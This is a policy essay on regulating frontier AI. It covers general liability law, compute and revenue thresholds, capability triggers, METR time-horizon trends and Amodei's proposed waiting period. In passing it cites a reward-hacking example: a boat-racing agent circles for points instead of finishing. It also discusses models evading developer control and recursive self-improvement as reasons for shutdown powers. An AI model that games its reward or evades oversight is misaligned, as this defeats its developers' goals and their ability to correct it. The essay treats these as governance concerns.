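In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) offers "a defense of doing less". He argues that people tend to greet a new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the legislation often protects big companies and quickly goes out of date. General laws against fraud, negligence and theft apply whatever tool someone uses. He thinks courts can adapt these laws to AI case by case, and that new laws should be rare, modest and general.

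Defamation law is an example of how this could work. ChatGPT produced a false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been in prison for bribery. No human wrote the statement, but Dickinson explains that American defamation law has never required a human author. The test is whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, and a company can be at fault for designing its product carelessly.

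Dickinson also discusses elevators. Judges applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to them, but legislatures passed detailed rules anyway. Many states made it illegal for anyone under 18 to operate an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute, which is a walking pace. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Some details in Dickinson's footnotes suggest otherwise. Early elevator statutes also required automatic doors and safety clutches, which stop a falling elevator. Those requirements have aged much better than the rules about operators. In 1895, Wisconsin's highest court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the person suing had no contract with it. New York's highest court dropped the contract requirement in 1916, in a case about a defective automobile wheel. General law did adapt, but people injured in the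 meantime could lose their cases.

Relying on general law is a good default if AI remains an ordinary technology. It is much less adequate for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and a company worth $5 billion can't pay $50 billion in damages. Gabriel Weil, whose proposal Bullock describes, would still rely mainly on liability but add compulsory insurance, punitive damages and, for certain harms, strict liability, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect AI companies before anything went wrong.

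Courts also need evidence, and someone whose savings disappear in an AI-run fraud may never find out which model was involved or what its developer knew. Incident reports and preserved logs would help courts apply general law, so a person who shares Dickinson's outlook could accept them more easily than a licensing scheme. Such a person would probably still worry that large companies will shape the rules, and there is some reason to, since SB 53 requires roughly what those companies were already doing.

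Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, takes nearly the opposite view. She argues that transformative AI needs new legal infrastructure, including new institutions for making and applying rules. She and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed a market in regulation. As Bullock describes such schemes, the government would certify private regulators, which would compete to offer their services to AI companies. California has taken a step in this direction with SB 813, a 2026 law that creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems.

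Private regulators could hire experts faster than a government and change their methods more easily, which would help with both medical software and general AI. But companies would be tempted to pick the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and many of the ratings were far too generous. Winter and Bullock note that Hadfield and Clark's proposal depends on a competent, well-funded government office to supervise the private regulators. So a legislature that wanted this system would have to start by hiring experts, as it would for radical optionality.

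### Are these measures too weak if general AI is near?

Someone who expects general AI within two years could object that these measures are far too little. Sarma and colleagues partly agree, since many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time on the shortest timelines. They therefore advise governments to start with whatever they can do quickly. A whistleblower law or a reporting duty could take effect within months, long before a new testing office would be ready.

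Winter and Bullock answer that people who want strict regulation should support these measures anyway, because an international ban on the most advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Their strategy leaves open when a government should move from collecting information to restricting development, and a legislature that never decides could keep preparing until it is too late.

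In November 2026 California published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which Hadfield and three other experts advised. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. It could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

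A sceptic would probably object most to the baseline standards, because they would apply to every AI company from the first day. The other powers would impose less if the feared systems never appeared. If no model could design its successor, a ban on letting models do so would restrict nobody, provided the state defined the ban narrowly enough to exclude ordinary programming tools. A shutdown power would require little of companies until the state used it, beyond making sure that their models could be shut down.

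### Can governments misuse these powers?

Even a power that imposes no burden while unused can do harm if officials abuse it. A governor could threaten to shut down a company's model because the company had supported an opponent. Bullock admits that there is no guarantee against the abuse of new powers. But he thinks companies may prefer a government that can regulate competently to one that panics when the public demands action.

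Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their programme for this reason. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which, as they see it, the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company for its position in contract negotiations. They add that in a real emergency, officials might need to take the same actions, such as removing a company from military supply chains.

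Most of radical optionality carries less of this risk. Knowing how to test a model doesn't by itself let an official close a company. Information can still be misused. For example, a government that wanted to spy on its critics would be interested in a report on how well a model breaks into computers. Winter and Bullock suggest a further safeguard, a law barring officials from using AI systems that fail to refuse illegal orders in tests. This law would be worth having even without general AI, because today's models could already help an official search through millions of private messages.

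A legislature that wants a shutdown power could limit it in a similar way. It could let the state stop a model at once but require a judge to confirm the order within a few days, on evidence the company could challenge. If general AI were close, the state could still act in time. If it never came, a company facing a politically motivated order would lose a few days of business and could go to court to get its model running again.

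## Can computing power decide which models a rule covers?

SB 53 imposes duties only on developers that have trained a model using more than a certain number of arithmetic operations, a limit known as a compute threshold. Officials can use the threshold to decide which models a rule covers without deciding whether any of them is a general AI, so people with opposite views of AI's future can apply it the same way.

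FLOP stands for floating-point operations. A model's FLOP count measures the total work done in training, regardless of how fast the chips are. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled.

### Why drafters chose training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, because it has to plan how many chips to use and for how long. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Large amounts of compute are so expensive that a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies.

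The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) directs the officials who review its definitions to favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on computing power does well on all three criteria, but one such as "able to help make a biological weapon" does badly because a developer may not know whether a model fits it until after training.

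Legislators use training compute as a proxy for danger from AI, a compromise similar to using speed as a proxy for danger on the road. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that a limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, although some people drive dangerously at 40.

Using computing power as a proxy still depends on an assumption about what is feasible, namely that the dangerous models will be the ones that needed the most computing to train. Someone who thinks general AI is impossible can accept that, and so can someone who expects it next year from ever larger training runs. But the threshold would miss a general AI built with a new method that needed little computing.

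### The thresholds in the EU, California and New York

The EU has the lowest threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then take extra steps, such as testing the model and protecting it from theft. The European Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of an equally capable model below the threshold.

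California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. Its $500 million revenue test is based on the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same two numbers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law does not cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models.

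| Law | Threshold | Computing that counts | Revenue test | A model below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Work meant to improve the model before release, including making synthetic training data | None | The Commission can designate it |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Original training and later modifications, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | $500 million, for the heaviest duties | Outside the definition |
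| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | Outside the definition |

Both American laws cover only foundation models, which are fairly general models that learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks. But a narrow model can be enough to cause some of the worst harms. A program built only to design proteins falls outside both laws, however much computing its training took, even if someone could use it to design a pathogen.

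President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with this by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. A developer could have avoided the lower threshold, even for a model trained on every known protein sequence, by adding enough other data. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

### Working out whether a model is covered

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute:

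$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *D* is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in the training data. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

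$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

The model's training compute is well above the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. It is about the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. To pass California's threshold with the same number of parameters, a developer would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

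The estimate is less useful close to a threshold. Pistillo and colleagues note that the industry has no standard way to measure and report training compute, and that companies may find "creative ways" to stay under a limit. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a developer whose estimate came to 1.05 × 10^26 would have a reason to look for a counting method that gave a lower total.

Two companies can also split the training of one model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10^26, so the law would seem to treat the result as a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company passed the threshold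 by itself. A court could decide that the second company must count the first company's operations, but the text doesn't clearly settle the question.

### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that first took *C* operations will need only *T* after

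$$t = \frac{\ln(C/T)}{\ln r} \text{ years}$$

If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations will take 10^25 after ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years. By late 2027, a developer could then use a tenth of the computing to match a model that had barely crossed California's threshold when the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the developer would have no obligations under the law.

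A threefold fall each year is roughly in line with the past. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a basic program to label photographs with 93% accuracy fell 200-fold between 2017 and 2021, from $1,000 to $5. The computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about four. Better methods would have to account for the remaining factor of 50, or about 2.7-fold a year. For language models, researchers including some at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly threefold a year.

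Nobody knows whether this will continue. If the amount of computing needed only halved each year, the tenfold drop would take 3.3 years. If AI began to do most AI research and the amount fell fivefold a year, the drop would take 1.4 years.

A compute threshold can give officials time to learn from the first model with a new ability before other developers can match it with too little compute to be covered. Suppose the first model able to do most AI research takes 10^27 operations to train. Both American laws and the EU's would cover it. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold each year, then by the same formula other developers would need about 2.1 years to match it below California's threshold and 4.2 years to do so below the EU's.

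They might have less time if developers copied the first model's abilities through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. The New York State Senate's 2025 text explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model. The amended definition doesn't mention distillation, so a distilled model that took less than 10^26 operations to train is probably outside it.

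### Computing power used after training

A developer can improve a finished model by giving it a web browser, writing better instructions, or letting it try a problem many times and choose the best answer. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which such improvements, including some cheap fine-tuning, raised performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times would. On tasks where the gain is 20-fold, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26 but still fall below even the EU's threshold.

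Much of this work is too small to noticeably change the total. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses 8 × 10^11 operations per token. If it processes ten million tokens to work on one hard problem, it uses 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the number used to train it. Neither American law counts this computing when people are simply using the model.

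One response is a safety buffer, a threshold set lower than the level that worries legislators. If that level is 10^26 operations, allowing for a 30-fold gain means lowering the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^24, which would cover many models that nobody considers dangerous. A smaller buffer might be reasonable for models that anyone can download, since their developers can't withdraw them after someone finds a way to improve them.

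### Governance misspecification

Winter and Bullock call this kind of failure governance misspecification. It happens when a rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose, either because the rule was drafted carelessly or because the technology has changed. They took the idea from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers wanted a program to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to drive in circles collecting the same bonuses and never finished the race.

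American export control is a close precedent for a compute threshold. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers became faster, officials kept raising the limit, which reached 85 billion by the end of 2000. But by the late 1990s buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Raising the limit couldn't solve that problem, yet the government kept using this measure until 2006.

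California's vetoed SB 1047 would have combined its $100 million cost test with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, measuring cost at the average price of renting computing power when training began. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $139 million and the bill would cover the model. At $1.40 an hour, it would cost $97 million and the bill wouldn't apply, although the model would be just as capable.

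Winter and Bullock's main example is DeepSeek's model, whose final training run apparently cost far too little to meet SB 1047's cost test. Changing the cost threshold alone would not have brought the model under the bill, because its training also used too little computing power. DeepSeek reported that its base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of what the bill required.

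Under a version of SB 1047 that the California State Assembly analysed, a state agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million cost test would have stayed in the statute. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold enough to cover DeepSeek's model, the cost test would still have excluded it. Legislators probably added the cost test to assure startups that only very large businesses would face the new duties.

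The example does not show that SB 1047 would have missed a catastrophe, because a model can be among the best at reasoning without being able to kill many people. But according to SB 53's findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and California may then need another law.

### Too many models and too few

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that a fixed compute threshold will soon cover both too much and too little. Cheaper computing lets more developers cross it, while better methods make the models below it more capable.

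The number of models above a fixed threshold can grow quickly, which could overwhelm a regulator that expected to read reports on only a few. According to Pistillo and colleagues, two models had used more than 10^23 operations by 2017, and more than 200 had by 2024. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

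Whether 148 models are too many for a threshold to cover depends on the law's purpose. If legislators want to watch only the most advanced models, the threshold is too low. If they want to prevent mass deaths, the hundredth model able to help with a biological weapon is as worrying as the first. The threshold would then cover too many models only if most of them proved harmless or society became better at defending itself.

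A moving threshold could keep the number of covered models steady. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expected this rule to add about 15 models a year. But the law would stop covering a dangerous model as soon as someone trained a large enough new one, and a developer might not know how much computing power its rivals had used.

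Another proposal adjusts the threshold for efficiency. A law might specify 10^25 operations "at 2023 efficiency", so the actual number would fall as training methods improved. Pistillo and colleagues warn that there is no agreed way to calculate this adjustment. A method that cuts the computation needed to train a model for translation by two-thirds might hardly help with chemistry, but the law would need a single figure for both.

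### Rules for companies

A law can instead cover a company and everything it develops. That avoids the EU's difficulty in deciding when a modified model counts as a new one. It also covers small models and models the company never releases, so it suits a world where general AI first appears inside a large developer.

SB 53 uses compute to decide which developers it covers, then applies its heaviest duties only to those with enough revenue. This spares companies that can't afford those duties, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Suppose investors give a new laboratory $5 billion, and it trains a model with 10^27 operations before it has any customers. With no revenue, it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of risks from internal use. A company that grows from $100 million in revenue in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 also avoids these duties until January 2028,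 because the test uses the previous year's revenue.

New York has the same gap. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state used to identify large developers by their use of computing power, and that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. Companies now face one standard in both states, but New York gave up a test that might have covered a rich laboratory without a product.

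Spending on AI research would be a better test, because a laboratory has to spend money before it can earn any. Accountants would have to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research spending, though they already make similar judgements for research tax credits. A spending test would still miss a frugal developer like DeepSeek and anyone who downloads a capable model and misuses it.

### Rules for uses

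In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) want regulators to concentrate on what people do with AI. A general-purpose model might screen job applicants, draft a contract or write a children's story, and the dangers of these uses have little in common. The features that stay the same across them are mostly technical, such as size and training compute. They argue that rules about those features end up broad but shallow.

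They are right about discrimination, invented legal citations and unsuitable stories. A training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations does not protect a job applicant whom a small program rejects unfairly. A rule requiring employers to test their hiring software protects that applicant however much compute was used to train the software, and it works just as well if general AI never arrives.

The argument is weaker for harms that come from the model's abilities rather than from an approved use. People who use a model for a cyberattack don't apply for permission first. If a developer uses a model to design its successor, that use may have no customer and no regulator. Someone who steals the model's weights can use it for anything. Wang and colleagues accept that technical proxies sometimes have a place, provided that regulators use them sparingly and consider the alternatives.

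### A definition set by an agency

Legislators can also describe the kind of model that worries them and let a regulator work out the details. Winter and Bullock favour this because an agency can change its definition faster than a legislature can pass a bill. They admit that agencies are less accountable to voters, and that leaving a question of great economic importance to officials can raise constitutional problems. They suggest giving agencies narrow powers and having elected politicians supervise them.

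The EU's power to designate individual models is a limited version of this. A model trained with as little computing power as DeepSeek's would fall below the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission could still designate it after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission would first have to find out that the model existed and show that it was capable enough, which could be hard if the developer used it only internally.

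The table compares the options in the three cases.

| Who or what the rule covers | General AI never arrives | It arrives in decades | It arrives within a few years or is already here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above a fixed compute threshold | Covers more and more ordinary models but misses small, dangerous ones | Badly out of date by then | Probably covers the first general AI, but not cheaper ones that follow |
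| Companies above a revenue threshold | Burdens mostly those that can afford it | Needs updating as the industry changes | Covers rich companies' internal models but misses laboratories without products |
| Companies above a research spending threshold | Also burdens companies whose research is harmless | Needs updating as research gets cheaper | Covers most likely developers of general AI but misses frugal ones |
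| Particular uses | Works well | Works well for lawful uses | Misses criminals and AI research inside companies |
| Models that an agency defines | Works if the agency resists widening its own role | Works if the agency keeps its experts | Works only if the agency already has experts and acts quickly |

Pistillo and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. That makes sense for reporting duties, because a developer covered by mistake loses some staff time, and a missed model may still come to light through a whistleblower or an incident. The same threshold is much harder to defend as the basis for a ban or a prison sentence. A developer could go to prison for training a harmless model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, while a rival with a better method could legally build a more dangerous one with half as many.

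## Can a rule take effect when AI reaches a given capability?

A compute threshold covers a model based on how much computation was used to train it, whether or not the model can do anything dangerous. Legislators can instead pass a conditional rule now, with duties that begin only when a stated trigger occurs. If the trigger is a level of demonstrated or expected ability, it is called a capability threshold.

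For example, a law might require stronger protection against theft for any model that can complete a month-long software project without help. People who think no model will ever do that can vote for the law because they expect the requirement never to apply, and people who expect such a model next year can vote for it because the requirement will be in place in time. Mengesha's proposed registry of emergency plans relies on the same idea, because companies and governments can disclose their plans without agreeing on how likely an emergency is.

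### From company promises to law

AI companies adopted conditional rules before legislatures did. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Holden Karnofsky popularised the name "if-then commitments" for these promises. Typically, a company promises that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, then it will not release the model without safeguards that stop users from getting that help.

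Anthropic calls its thresholds AI Safety Levels, OpenAI sorts risks into High and Critical, and DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha finds that these policies name the people who decide and contain firm promises to hold a model back if the safeguards are missing. But Anthropic has also said that it may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. This exception lets the least careful developer weaken everyone else's promises, although one company's restraint may achieve little if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model.

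California's SB 53 gives such promises some legal force. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models also asks developers to define levels of risk in advance. In both places developers set their own triggers, and in California they can later replace a trigger they find inconvenient.

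In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer sufficient. The company then drafted a federal bill with a trigger that developers couldn't rewrite. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes how it would work:

1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically test each leading developer's models.
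2. An evaluator looks for the potential to cause at least $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.
3. An evaluator who finds such a danger has 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department.
4. The department presents the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who decides whether to stop the release.

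TechSpot points out that a model able to cause $999 million in damage and kill 49 people would apparently escape the rule. Any numerical limit will exclude cases just below it. A more serious problem is that no test gives its results in dollars or deaths. An evaluator might see a model break into a simulated power grid in six out of ten attempts, but would then have to guess how much damage real criminals could do with it. Two honest evaluators could get the same test result and disagree about whether the model met the trigger.

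### Which ability should start the duty?

Sarma and colleagues want governments to choose concrete signs that would make them reconsider their plans. They suggest two: AI systems completing several-week software projects without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

The software test would be easier to use in a law, because evaluators can set a project and check whether the program works. Nobody has an agreed way to calculate what share of research AI has automated. If AI wrote 95% of a laboratory's code while people chose every experiment, the automated share would be 95% measured by lines of code but might be zero measured by decisions.

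A duty should usually take effect when a model gains the ability that makes the duty necessary. Rules against helping with biological weapons should begin when a model can give that help, and success at long software projects is weak evidence that it can. A general measure of ability makes more sense for a wider danger, such as AI that speeds up AI research.

Models that code well still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Drafters may be tempted to use coding as the trigger because it is easy to test, but a duty that depended only on coding could start long before AI can choose a promising research direction. Measuring only judgement could start the duty too late, because evaluators would spend months arguing about the scores.

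### Who measures, and what counts as proof?

Developers know their own models best, but they also have the most to lose from a result that brings expensive duties. Sarma and colleagues want the main testing organisations to be outside the leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the law should place independent evaluators inside these companies, with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the evaluator stayed independent. Credit-rating agencies had a similar arrangement with banks before 2008, so it would be safer for the government to choose the evaluator and charge the developer.

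Giving an evaluator good access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge between them without seeing it. A regulator applying a legal trigger would need to see all the evidence, and a court would need a way to review it in private.

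Whether a rule takes effect can depend on the standard of proof. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up in AI progress as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose a duty began once AI progress had doubled in speed, which is right at the best estimate. A developer would escape the duty if the law required strong proof of a doubling, but not if the duty applied whenever a doubling couldn't be ruled out.

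Anthropic used the more cautious standard in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It hadn't shown that the model had passed its threshold for help with weapons, but it couldn't rule that out. This standard is sensible when the safeguards are manageable. If the consequence were a ban, a developer would have to prove that its model lacked an ability, which gets harder as models improve.

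OpenAI's leaders would put the burden of proof on developers. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with companies proving that their safeguards work before they cross the next limit. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the government to prove the danger to a judge. If a test were inconclusive, the developer would have to wait under the OpenAI proposal but could release the model under Anthropic's. Since many tests will be inconclusive, who bears the burden of proof could matter more than the number that triggers the rule.

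### Observed or expected ability?

A trigger can depend on what a model has already done or on what later models will probably do. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research allows for both. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

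Using expected ability as the trigger gives a company time to build safeguards. If it waits until a model has shown a dangerous ability, it will have the model before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's announcement is also some evidence that a company will admit to crossing its own threshold, though Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had a legal reason not to understate its risks.

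But a trigger that depends on expected ability brings back the disagreement that conditional rules are supposed to avoid. The sceptic voted for the law because its duties would begin only if the ability appeared. If officials can start them on the basis of a forecast, the sceptic has in effect agreed to accept duties based on a forecast they think is wrong.

Drafters can avoid much of this problem by tying the trigger to observed ability and setting it well below the level that worries them. They still need a forecast to choose the trigger level, but legislators can debate that level once, in public, before anyone knows which company will reach it first.

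### How early should the trigger be?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and found the task length at which each model succeeded half the time, which they called the model's 50% time horizon. Task length here means how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish much faster.

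The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found, public models reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues and a government takes *L* months to respond to a trigger, the time horizon will meanwhile grow by a factor of

$$2^{L/3.6}$$

This is about 1.8 in three months and about 10 in a year. *L* has to include everything that happens between when a model reaches the trigger and when the protection is ready, such as running the test, arguing about the result, hiring staff and building the safeguards.

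Suppose legislators want safeguards in place before any model has a time horizon of 200 hours, which is five weeks of full-time work. They should divide 200 by the growth they expect during the response:

| Time needed to respond | Growth meanwhile | Where to set the trigger | When public models would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 112 hours | In about 7 months |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 63 hours | In about 4 months |
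| 12 months | 10 times | 20 hours | Already have |
| 24 months | 102 times | 2 hours | Already have |

At this rate, public models would reach a time horizon of 200 hours about ten months after November 2026. A government that needed a year to respond would be too late even if it started immediately. If it set the trigger at 200 hours and took a year to respond after models reached it, their time horizon would be about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, by the time it was ready.

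An early trigger can also impose a duty unnecessarily. If progress stopped at 100 hours, a 20-hour trigger would have imposed a duty for a danger that never came, whereas a 112-hour trigger would have imposed none. A sceptic therefore has a good reason to want a government that can respond quickly. Cutting the response time from twelve months to three would let legislators raise the trigger more than fivefold. Testing staff and secure facilities, which are worth having anyway, would help the government respond that quickly.

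Frequent testing would also help. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. A model could reach the trigger the day after a test and go undetected for a year, during which the time horizon could grow tenfold.

### How reliable is the measurement?

The doubling time may change. Cotra notes that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. If they went back to doubling every seven months, a 20-hour trigger would give 23 months of warning before they reached 200 hours. If they started doubling every two months, it would give less than seven months.

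The time horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 63 hours might really have one of 27 or 145 hours. At the current pace, with an error that large, a duty tied to the horizon would take effect about four months too early or too late.

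Even a perfect measurement of task length would not measure difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. It found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. So if the length of tasks AI can complete rises tenfold in one year, that doesn't imply that the next tenfold rise will be equally easy, or that AI has become ten times as dangerous.

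Results also differ between tests and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures OpenAI and Google collected from work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would take about 18 months to close. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than that, so the delay could be longer. If a law referred to models that "can do five weeks of work" without specifying how to measure this, its duties might begin in 2027 by one measure and years later by another.

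### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower improvement in AI so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. His November essay outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The government could also block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

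The speed limit would bar a developer that finished a model with "significantly greater capabilities" from using it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement or understanding.

This is a conditional rule that could apply many times. If progress stopped, nobody would build a significantly stronger model, so nobody would have to wait and a sceptic would have little reason to object. If progress continued, the rule would cover models that a company used only internally, and the wait would begin without evaluators having to prove that a model was dangerous.

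Its weak point is the word "significantly". Suppose each version of a model is 10% better than the one before. A developer could argue that no version is significantly better, but after eight versions the model would be more than twice as good. The law could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that went through a wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that the rule's wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait. He would prefer to pause AI research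 as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

Anthropic has promised to try a voluntary wait of 14 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research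 continues.

The value of a waiting period depends on what people do during it. In 90 days, an experienced team could test a model thoroughly and fix some of the problems it found. A government that had not yet hired such a team would probably spend the 90 days recruiting one.

### Is the plan regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan an obvious case of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

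Fixed costs do favour large companies. A $5 million audit takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. But the waiting period would cover only frontier models that were significantly better than earlier ones, so a firm that adapted a small model to process invoices would not have to wait. Sacks's objection is stronger against compulsory audits and embedded evaluators, particularly if Congress applied them to small developers. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Covering those models would worsen the problem Sacks describes.

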